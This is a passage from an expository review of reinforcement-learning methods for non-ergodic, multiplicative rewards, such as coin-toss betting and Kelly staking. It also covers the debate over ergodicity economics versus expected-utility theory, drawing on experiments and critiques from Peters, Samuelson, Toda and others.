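4. Train the agent on h(R_t) − h(R_{t−1}) instead of the original reward.

In the coin-toss game with a full stake, the typical change in wealth is always about 0.45 times the current wealth u. Integrating 1/(0.45u) gives about 2.2 ln x, so the method recovers the logarithm up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Under the new reward, a full stake earns about 0.9 on heads and −1.1 on tails, so the average reward is negative even though the average change in wealth is positive.

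Baumann and colleagues tested this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. The agent chose what fraction of its wealth to stake. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran each learned policy 100 times for 1,000 steps, with a starting wealth of 100.

| Training reward | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
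| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in the learned h | 17,517 | 956,884 |

Both transformations turn a losing policy into a winning one, but neither agent reached the optimum. A player who always stakes the Kelly fraction of 25 percent has a median wealth of about 49,800 after 1,000 rounds. The agent trained on log wealth was probably too cautious, since a constant stake of 10.2 percent would give a median of about 5,700 and an expected wealth of about 16,200, close to that agent's results.

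The learned function also can't be better than the logarithm, which is exactly right for this game, so the gap between the last two rows probably reflects chance in training. Baumann and colleagues note that the numbers vary between training runs. Agents with transformed rewards sometimes get stuck at a stake of zero, which leaves them with their original 100.

The standard agent's mean depends heavily on the number of test runs. When Baumann and colleagues ran its policy a million times, the mean rose from 115 to about 48,010. Almost all of the total must come from a small number of very lucky runs, which a sample of 100 will usually miss. The 100,000 training episodes included some of these lucky runs, so the agent learned to assign high values to risky stakes.

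Baumann and colleagues point out that standard PPO's average of 48,010 is higher than the 15,883 of the agent trained on log wealth, as expected of an agent that maximises the mean. But it is far below both the 956,884 that the agent with the learned function averaged over only 100 runs and the expected wealth of about 25 million from a constant stake of 25 percent. As far as we can tell from a million runs, standard PPO did badly even at maximising expected wealth, because the outcomes that contribute most to it are too rare to learn from.

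### Cart-pole and reacher

For other problems, Baumann and colleagues built the transformation into REINFORCE, an algorithm that completes an episode and then makes the actions in it more or less likely depending on how well the episode went. Their version fits a new transformation h after each episode. They compared it with ordinary REINFORCE over five runs on two standard simulations, and changed the physics between training and testing to check robustness.

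In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It trained on episodes of 100 steps with a pole of length 0.5 and was tested on 200 steps with a pole of length 1. The version with the transformation came slightly closer to the maximum score of 200 than ordinary REINFORCE did. In the reacher task, a two-part robot arm has to bring its tip to a target, and one part was lengthened from 1 to 1.5 for the test. The version with the transformation still worked, but ordinary REINFORCE scored close to the minimum reward.

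The cart-pole improvement is hard to attribute to the transformation. The maximum total reward is 200 in 200 steps, which suggests that the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Every squared change is then 1, so v is constant and h is a straight line, which leaves the reward unchanged. The danger in cart-pole is that the pole falls and ends the episode, but the running total does not show how close the pole is to falling, and the same would be true of the delivery robot in the crowd.

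The reacher result is more impressive, but it may have little to do with ergodicity. The arm starts far from the target and moves closer, so its penalties shrink over time. Dividing the penalties by their typical size gives more weight to the late, fine corrections, which probably improves performance under whichever criterion the designer uses.

The method needs a complete run before it can update the policy, so it doesn't fit algorithms that learn after every step. The run also has to contain changes to fit. Baumann and colleagues collected theirs in the coin-toss game with a full stake, and a stake of zero would have produced no changes. Finally, h depends only on the total, but in many problems the size of the next reward also depends on the state.

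### Estimating growth directly

Sheng and Baumann avoid learning a transformation. Their agent maximises a weighted combination of the usual discounted reward and the growth rate G along a single run:

(1 − λ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λ · G.

The weight λ ranges from 0, where the objective is ordinary discounted reward, to 1, where it is growth alone. If the total follows geometric Brownian motion with drift μ and volatility σ that depend on the state, G is the average of μ − σ²/2 over the states, weighted by the long-run share of time spent in each.

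A learning agent doesn't know μ or σ. The natural estimate of growth over N steps is the N-th root of the ratio between the new total and the old one, but this fails when totals can be negative, because the ratio of two negative numbers is positive. Sheng and Baumann instead add up the rewards in a window of N steps, call the sum S, and use

Ĝ = sign(S) · |S|^(1/N).

With N = 2, a sum of 100 becomes 10 and a sum of −100 becomes −10. They put this estimate into *multi-step Q-learning*, a version of Q-learning that uses N rewards in each update instead of one. The target for the value of the first action in the window is

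(1 − λ) · (discounted sum of the N rewards) + λ(1 − γᴺ) · Ĝ + γᴺ · (best value after the window).

The root makes large wins less attractive. A player with 100 who stakes everything twice ends with a change of +125, −10, −10 or −64, which averages 10.25. The corresponding values of Ĝ are 11.2, −3.2, −3.2 and −8, which average −0.8. A stake of 25 percent gives an average Ĝ of +0.76, and the stake that maximizes this average over one such window is about 32 percent. Baumann and colleagues report in their 2026 tutorial that the algorithm learns a winning strategy in the coin-toss game with λ = 1.

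But the root also shrinks large losses. A gamble that wins 4 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with probability 0.1 loses 6.4 on average, but with N = 2 the average of Ĝ is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so an agent with λ = 1 would prefer the gamble to doing nothing. Ĝ is therefore a reasonable substitute for growth when the danger is chasing rare wins, but a poor one when the danger is rare, large losses. Ĝ also depends on the units of the reward. If all rewards are 100 times as large, the reward part of the target grows by a factor of 100 and Ĝ by a factor of 10, so the same λ puts less weight on growth.

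Sheng and Baumann tested the algorithm on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, with N = 2, and on cart-pole with N = 5. It beat ordinary multi-step Q-learning with every positive λ they tried on Lunar Lander and with most on cart-pole. The median and the mean both improved. They plot the results without giving the scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

In cart-pole the growth term is also very small. The reward is +1 for each step with the pole up and −1 for dropping it. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, five good steps contribute 2.45 to the target through the ordinary rewards and 0.03 through Ĝ. Such a small term is unlikely to have a large effect on the policy.

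Sheng and Baumann prove that the update is a contraction if the agent knows the true growth rate, but the proof doesn't cover the estimate Ĝ. They also assume that the chain is aperiodic and that the process can get from any state to any other. With finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the state and action, these assumptions make the single-run average equal to the expected average, so the growth term has a clear purpose only if rewards depend on the accumulated total, as in the coin-toss game. The algorithm also needs a finite list of actions, and the designer has to tune both λ and N.

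### Repeating the decision within an episode

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, leave both the reward and the objective unchanged. Their agent faces the same decision several times in each training episode, and every outcome changes the wealth it takes into the next round.

In their simplest test, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, and a risky action halves it with probability p and otherwise doubles it. Expected wealth is the same for both actions when 0.5p + 2(1 − p) = 1.2, which gives p = 0.53. Typical growth is the same when 0.5ᵖ × 2^(1−p) = 1.2, which gives p = 0.37. Between these two *indifference points*, the risky action gives higher expected wealth but lower typical growth than the safe one. At p = 0.45, it multiplies expected wealth by 1.325 per round and typical wealth by 1.07.

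Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for each value of p and recorded how often they chose the safe action. Each agent used a small neural network whose only input was its current wealth. With one decision per episode, the agents switched from risky to safe near p = 0.53, as expected-value maximisers would. With more decisions per episode, the switch moved towards 0.37. The 2026 tutorial also describes a version that gives the agent a separate state for each time step, but it learns the growth-optimal policy more slowly and has to update from whole episodes.

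In a second test, the agent chose what fraction of its wealth to invest. A win triples the invested part and a loss leaves 20 percent of it. If the probability of winning is 0.5, investing everything maximises expected wealth, while investing 37.5 percent maximises long-run growth. Agents trained on single rounds learned to invest all or nothing. Agents trained on episodes of up to 20 rounds, investing the same fraction in every round, came close to the growth-optimal fraction. A single network that had to learn the right fraction for every winning probability needed longer training and was less stable.

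Investing everything in a favourable bet still maximises expected wealth when the bet is repeated. The agents depart from this policy because they learn from samples. With a winning probability of 0.5, a player who invests everything for 20 rounds turns 10 into about 121,000 on average, but the median result is 0.06. About 87 percent of the average comes from episodes with at least 18 wins, and only one episode in 5,000 has that many. Verbruggen and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 episodes, which would include about 20 of these. They also used the optimiser Adam, which limits how much any one outcome can change the network. The agents therefore learn mostly from typical episodes.

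The tutorial gives much the same explanation. The method is simple to use but fragile because it relies on the agent failing to maximise its stated objective, so more training data or a better optimiser could bring back the reckless policy. Standard PPO in the coin-toss game also trained on untransformed rewards over episodes long enough for very large wins, and it still learned stakes that ruin most players. Whether repetition leads to caution seems to depend on training details that nobody has yet studied systematically.

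### Comparison with risk-sensitive learning

Most risk-sensitive learning algorithms also transform the return R, usually with a fixed exponential like Howard and Matheson's, here β · exp(βR), where a negative β means caution. This function suits a return if changes in the transformed return have a constant mean and variance. Baumann and colleagues found that this requires the return to grow like the logarithm of time, as when a robot makes fast progress at first and then slows down.

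Risk-sensitive learning and the ergodicity approach are therefore equivalent for returns of this kind, but the coin-toss game doesn't produce such returns. When Baumann and colleagues tried the exponential on it, a positive β soon produced numbers too large for the computer, and a negative β always led to a stake of zero. The zero stakes make sense because, in a single round with β = −1, the best bet is about 0.25 units of money whether the player has 100 or 10,000, which is a fraction close to zero. The exponential works much better on log wealth.

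Risk-sensitive learning has stronger theoretical support than the three approaches above. *P&L Average Risk-aware MDPs* (Wang and Delage, 2025) adapts relative value iteration and RVI Q-learning to risk-aware average criteria. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the Q-learning version converges with probability one if the agent can estimate each update without bias. The three approaches have no such proof for the versions that people run. But a risk-sensitive designer has to choose the transformation and the degree of caution, whereas with a learned function h, both come from the data.

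### Beyond small test problems

In their tutorial, Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have applied all three approaches only to relatively simple environments, and that there is no established measure of how non-ergodic a benchmark is. The coin-toss and investment problems have known growth-optimal answers, so they are good tests of whether a method finds them. Cart-pole, the reacher and Lunar Lander are less informative because their rewards don't grow with what the agent has accumulated. In all of these experiments the agent also trained on many fresh episodes before it was evaluated, whereas an agent that has to learn during its only run can't start again after ruin.

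Betting on real events is harder because the agent also has to estimate the probabilities. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had language models bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with the change in log wealth as the reward. The models could study past results and build their own forecasts. Every model lost money on average over five attempts, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8 percent. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3 percent made a profit difficult. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

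An agent with the right objective can still lose money if its forecasts are wrong. Suppose a bet at even odds wins 52 percent of the time, but the agent believes it wins 60 percent of the time. The agent will stake 20 percent of its wealth instead of the correct 4 percent and lose about 1.2 percent of its wealth per bet in the long run, although the bet is favourable. Grady and colleagues mention that the professional gambler Bill Benter staked less than the Kelly fraction for this reason.

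A log-wealth objective has also reached the training of large models. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, used one in the trading environments for a language model with 120 billion parameters. They score each attempt against a group of 16 attempts at the same task. If X is the factor by which an attempt multiplied its wealth, its score is

(1/β) · (X^β / (average of X^β over the group) − 1).

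As β approaches 0, the score becomes the difference in log wealth from the group's average, which is the Kelly objective. At β = 1, it is the difference in wealth relative to the average. Pure log wealth gives a ruined attempt a score of minus infinity, which would break the training update. Zarov and colleagues chose β = 0.2582, so no score can fall below about −3.9.

In a large group, this score favours policies with a high expected value of X^β. This is Howard and Matheson's criterion on log wealth with θ = −0.26. Maximizing it in the coin-toss game would mean staking about 34 percent, somewhat more than the Kelly fraction. Across attempts, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with log wealth, compared with 0.82 for the standard group score. Zarov and colleagues don't compare models trained with and without this objective, so its effect on trading performance is unknown.

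## Should a single agent maximise expected value?

A player who stakes everything in every round of the coin-toss game maximises expected wealth and almost certainly loses nearly all of it. Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory draws a general conclusion from examples like this in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), and Baumann and colleagues apply it to reinforcement learning. The argument has four premises:

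1. The agent runs once.
2. An expected value averages over many runs, nearly all of which the agent will never have.
3. Over a long horizon, the agent receives the time average along its own run.
4. The agent should maximise what it will receive.

The agent should therefore maximise the time average rather than the expected value. When rewards multiply, it should maximise the average growth rate, because average winnings per round don't show whether a stake is good or mediocre.

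Baumann and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If half of its journeys are very fast and the other half end in a crash, the average score over journeys can still be high, but a passenger takes only one of them. Supporters call the wider programme *ergodicity economics*. All four premises are open to objections.

### One run or a thousand copies

Unlike a passenger taking one journey, a manufacturer may have thousands of cars on the road. Suppose a designer deploys 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy chooses between a certain reward of 4 per step and a coin toss that leads to 10 or 0 per step forever. If every copy chooses the toss and uses its own coin, the expected total is 5,000 per step, with a standard deviation of about 158. The total is therefore almost certain to exceed the 4,000 from the safe option, so a designer who cares only about the total should maximise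 expected value.

Peters accepts the use of expected values in two cases: when many participants share their payouts, and when the expected value equals a single participant's time average. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) quotes the passage from one of his earlier papers.

Pooling only works if the copies have separate luck. If one coin decides for all 1,000, the total is either 10,000 or 0, and the designer is in the same position as a single agent. Copies of one program are likely to share some of their luck, because they have the same flaws and may face the same market crash. In a related result, Steiner, Robson and Samuelson show in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* that maximising growth is equivalent to a utility maximisation problem when risks strike individuals separately, and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when risks strike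 everyone at once. Where rewards multiply, the copies also have to share their gains and losses as they go, because averaging separate fortunes at the end requires a number of copies that grows exponentially with time.

### Does an expected value need other runs?

Peters writes that a decision-maker does not "harvest the average psychological consequences of the actions of my multiverse clones". Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility theory does not assume that anyone does. The theory ranks probability distributions by a score. An option that yields amount x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on has the score p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + …, where the *utility function* U measures how much the person values each amount. Nobody has to receive the score, and it may not match any possible outcome.

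The usual justifications for this rule, by Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage, start from conditions on consistent choice rather than from repetition. One condition is *independence*, which requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. A person whose choices meet all the conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, even in a decision that occurs only once.

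This is a good defence of maximising expected *utility*, but not of maximising expected *reward*. The conditions guarantee that some function U exists, but U need not be the amount of money or the sum of the rewards. A learning agent that maximises its expected total winnings has a utility proportional to its winnings, and this choice of utility ruins it in the coin-toss game.

### What a long run delivers

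The agent can maximise the time average along its run only if this average is the same on almost every run. The coin toss for 10 or 0 gives different averages on different runs, so the agent still needs a rule for comparing uncertain averages, and Peters's argument doesn't include one.

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object to both kinds of average in a world that never resets. The agent can't estimate an expected sum of rewards, because it can't return to the start and try again. A high average along its one run may only mean it was lucky enough to end up in a good part of the world. They propose judging an agent by *deviation regret*, which assesses its behaviour in the situations it actually met rather than against an optimal course it could never have followed.

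Even when the long-run average is certain, real horizons are finite. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, analyses an investor who keeps a fixed share x of wealth in a risky asset and the rest in a safe one. The safe asset returns r per year, and the risky one follows geometric Brownian motion with drift μ and volatility σ. The logarithm of wealth after T years then has a normal distribution with

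mean (r + (μ − r)x − σ²x²/2) · T and standard deviation σx√T.

The growth rate over T years has standard deviation σx/√T. If r = 1 percent, μ = 5 percent and σ = 20 percent, and the investor puts everything in the risky asset, the growth rate averages 3 percent a year. Its standard deviation is 4 percentage points over 25 years and 2 points over 100 years. The law of large numbers makes the growth rate more predictable as T grows, but the spread in wealth widens. A run one standard deviation below the median has 37 percent of the median wealth after 25 years and 14 percent after 100.

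An investor who always keeps half in each asset has a growth rate of 2.5 percent. If this investor and a fully invested one hold the same risky asset, the fully invested one has only a 69 percent probability of being ahead after 100 years, and it takes about 1,100 years for this probability to reach 95 percent. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* confirms that superior performance can take a very large number of rounds when the risks are high, though a moderate number can be enough when they are low.

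Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation of 1,000 gamblers who each started with 1,000 and made 700 bets. Each bet returned an average of 1.14 for every 1 staked. With Kelly stakes, the median gambler finished with 17,269, and 166 gamblers multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but 130 did not finish ahead and the worst result was 18. With half the Kelly stake, the median was 8,043, only 46 did not finish ahead, and the worst result was 145.

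Doctor and colleagues give a more extreme example with three rounds and a starting wealth of $10,000. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. On average, A shrinks wealth by 3 powers of ten per round and B by 19, so A has the higher growth rate. But B turns $10,000 into $10 million with probability 0.9997, while A leaves a thousandth of a cent, and virtually everyone would choose B. Over an endless run B destroys wealth faster, so the example is an objection to using the growth rate over a short horizon.

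Ford and Kay (2023) argue in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that psychology is fundamental to any general theory of decisions under uncertainty, and that ergodicity economics cannot remove it. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) take Ford and Kay to believe that ergodicity economics operates only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They answer that uncertainty is large in the regime where their model operates.

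The portfolio example supports them on this point, since a growth rate of 3 percent with a standard deviation of 4 points is far from certain. But this uncertainty weakens the third premise. An investor with a 25-year horizon doesn't know what growth rate they will get, so it is reasonable to ask how much spread they will tolerate, which is a question about attitudes to risk.

### Is the fastest growth the best result?

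The strongest mathematical support for maximising growth is a theorem from 1961, which Breiman proved in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. A gambler plays independent rounds of the same game and may divide the fortune among several bets, in a way that depends on everything that has happened so far. Let S*ₙ be the fortune after n rounds of a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of the growth factor in each round, and Sₙ the fortune under any other strategy. Then:

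- With probability one, the ratio Sₙ/S*ₙ approaches a finite limit, and the expected value of this limit is at most 1.
- If the other strategy never risks everything, and its shortfalls in expected log growth add up to infinity over all rounds, then S*ₙ/Sₙ goes to infinity with probability one.

Informal statements of the theorem express the second condition as "essentially different". A gambler who bets badly ten times and then switches to the log-optimal strategy stays behind by a finite factor, while one who always bets a fraction other than the log-optimal one in a coin-tossing game falls behind without limit.

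The proof compares the growth factors of the two strategies in one round, V* for the log-optimal strategy and V for the other. Moving a small part of the fortune from the log-optimal bets to the other bets can't raise the expected logarithm, which implies that E[V/V*] is at most 1. The ratio of the other strategy's fortune to the log-optimal one therefore never rises on average, and because it is also positive, it converges by a standard theorem. In the coin-toss game, the ratio of the fortune of a player who stakes everything to that of a Kelly player is multiplied by 4/3 on heads and 2/3 on tails. The expected ratio is exactly 1 after every round, yet the ratio goes to zero on almost every run.

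Breiman also proved that, for most games, the log-optimal gambler has a shorter expected time to reach a sufficiently large target than a gambler using any essentially different strategy.

The economist Paul Samuelson denied that the log-maximiser's long-run advantage was a reason to adopt the same strategy. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), a reprint of a 1971 paper, criticises the belief that maximising the geometric mean in every round comes close to maximising expected utility at the end. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), first published in 1979, he conceded that the log-maximiser would beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of plays, but he preferred to act on his own tastes for risk.

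Toda's investor shows how such tastes can persist over any horizon. Let the utility of final wealth W be W^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures *relative risk aversion*. At η = 0 the investor maximises expected wealth, and as η approaches 1 the formula behaves like the logarithm. Working out the expected utility and converting it into an equivalent certain growth rate gives

r + (μ − r)x − ησ²x²/2.

At η = 1 this is the long-run growth rate. The horizon T has dropped out, so a longer run doesn't move an investor with η = 2 any closer to the log-maximiser. With the same numbers as before:

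| Share in risky asset | η = 0 (expected wealth) | η = 1 (growth rate) | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The investor with η = 2 should put half in the risky asset. To them, the growth-optimal portfolio is worth no more than the safe asset, whether over 10 years or 10,000, although in the long run it almost surely outgrows a portfolio with any other fixed share. As the horizon lengthens, unlucky runs become rarer but leave the investor much poorer, and at η = 2 they dominate expected utility, much as lucky runs dominate expected wealth.

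Ziemba, who defends Kelly investing, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct. He also quotes Markowitz, who did not object to saying that the faster-growing portfolio "does better" in the long run, but added that this doesn't mean an investor with a finite life and imminent spending needs should choose it. According to Ziemba, Luenberger showed that investors who care only about the infinite tail of their wealth should judge a portfolio by the mean, or the mean and variance, of log wealth. The growth criterion then follows from a preference for ignoring everything that happens in finite time.

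A further difficulty is that someone who only maximises the growth of wealth never spends any of it. Toda describes a person who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income and has to decide how much to consume and invest in each period. Doctor and colleagues similarly point out that people want to avoid large temporary drops in income and to spend more while raising children, which a single growth rate can't express. The same difficulty applies to an agent that collects and uses rewards along the way.

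### Is a log reward a preference?

Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century to describe how people value money. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, attributes the logarithm to the dynamics of wealth rather than to taste, because when wealth grows by random factors, the expected change in its logarithm equals the growth rate along almost every run. He notes that Bernoulli also accepted a square-root utility, which has no such interpretation, and warns that people can use the freedom to choose a utility function to justify reckless behaviour.

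Ford and Kay describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification". Toda adds that, for the investor above, the theory gives the same answer as expected utility with η = 1. He calls it pseudoscience, mainly because it has produced few testable predictions. That label goes too far, because the theory does predict a specific portfolio, as he acknowledges. He is right, however, that it predicts little about income and consumption.

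Both sides are partly right. If an agent wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible, the dynamics determine what it should maximise: expected log wealth when outcomes multiply, and expected wealth when they add. But wanting the fastest growth is a preference, and Samuelson didn't share it. The two views also lead to different predictions about people. If the utility of wealth is a fixed trait, risk aversion should stay the same when the dynamics change. If people maximise growth, the risk-aversion parameter η should be 0 for additive gambles and 1 for multiplicative ones.

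Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this on 18 people in a brain scanner. Each person received 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, on each of two days. They first watched images change their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner, and on the other it multiplied wealth by a factor between roughly one half and two. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles without seeing the results. Each gamble gave an even chance of one of two images. At the end of each day, the computer picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied them to the participant's wealth.

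| | Additive day | Multiplicative day |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-maximising η | 0 | 1 |
| Most likely η in the data | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Log-utility choices where the theories disagree | 49% | 72% |

Risk aversion rose in every participant, by 1.001 on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.83 to 1.17. The model comparison gave a 97.6 percent probability that the growth-maximising model described more participants than either of its rivals, a version of prospect theory (a psychological model of choice under risk) and a utility function with the same η on both days. The evidence for the additive day is weaker than these figures imply, because in the 25 choices where linear and logarithmic utility disagreed, participants followed each about half the time, while a growth-maximiser would have followed linear utility.

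Doctor and colleagues criticised a preliminary version of the study. Participants received only the final amount, so a proper analysis would apply expected utility to that amount and not to each gamble. Products are also harder to calculate than sums, and people tend to avoid options whose probabilities they can't assess, which could explain the extra caution on the multiplicative day. Even a clean refutation of expected utility would not be new, since Allais and others found violations decades ago.

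Another problem is that Meder and colleagues limited each day's payout to between 0 and 2,000 kroner. On the additive day, this limit was symmetric around the starting amount. On the multiplicative day, ten gambles could easily push wealth past 2,000 kroner but never below 0, so the limit cut off only gains. A participant who knew about the limit and wanted the highest expected payout would have had a reason to be more cautious on that day. Meder and colleagues claim only that growth-maximising behaviour is possible in some people under specific laboratory conditions, and they call for replication at several centres.

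### Which goals a reward can express

An agent that maximises expected reward can still maximise growth if its designer sets the reward to the change in log wealth. How far this freedom to choose the reward goes is a mathematical question. Elelimy and colleagues build on a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues, which starts from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of actions and observations. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, they can be represented as the goal of maximising the expected discounted sum of some reward. The axioms include the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and one about time, *temporal γ-indifference*, which requires that putting the same step in front of any two futures scales the difference between their values by the discount factor γ.

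Suppose an agent observes only the factor by which each step multiplies its wealth, and cares only about its final wealth. The order of the factors doesn't affect the final amount, so γ has to be 1, and the rewards for the separate factors have to add up to the utility of their product. Only the logarithm turns products into sums, so log utility is the only possible goal. If the agent also observes its wealth, any utility function U is possible, because the designer can set each reward to U(W_t) − U(W_{t−1}), and these rewards add up to the total change in utility. The result therefore covers Samuelson's tastes as well as Kelly's, and gives no reason to prefer either.

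Some reasonable goals cannot be expressed as maximising expected reward. For example, an agent might seek the highest expected average subject to at least a 75 percent chance of averaging 4 or more. This agent prefers a certain 4 to a coin toss for 10 or 0. If each option is mixed equally with a certain 4, the agent prefers the mixed toss, which just meets the requirement and has the higher expected average. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and no reward function can produce it, with or without a logarithm. The designer has to impose the 75 percent requirement as a separate constraint.
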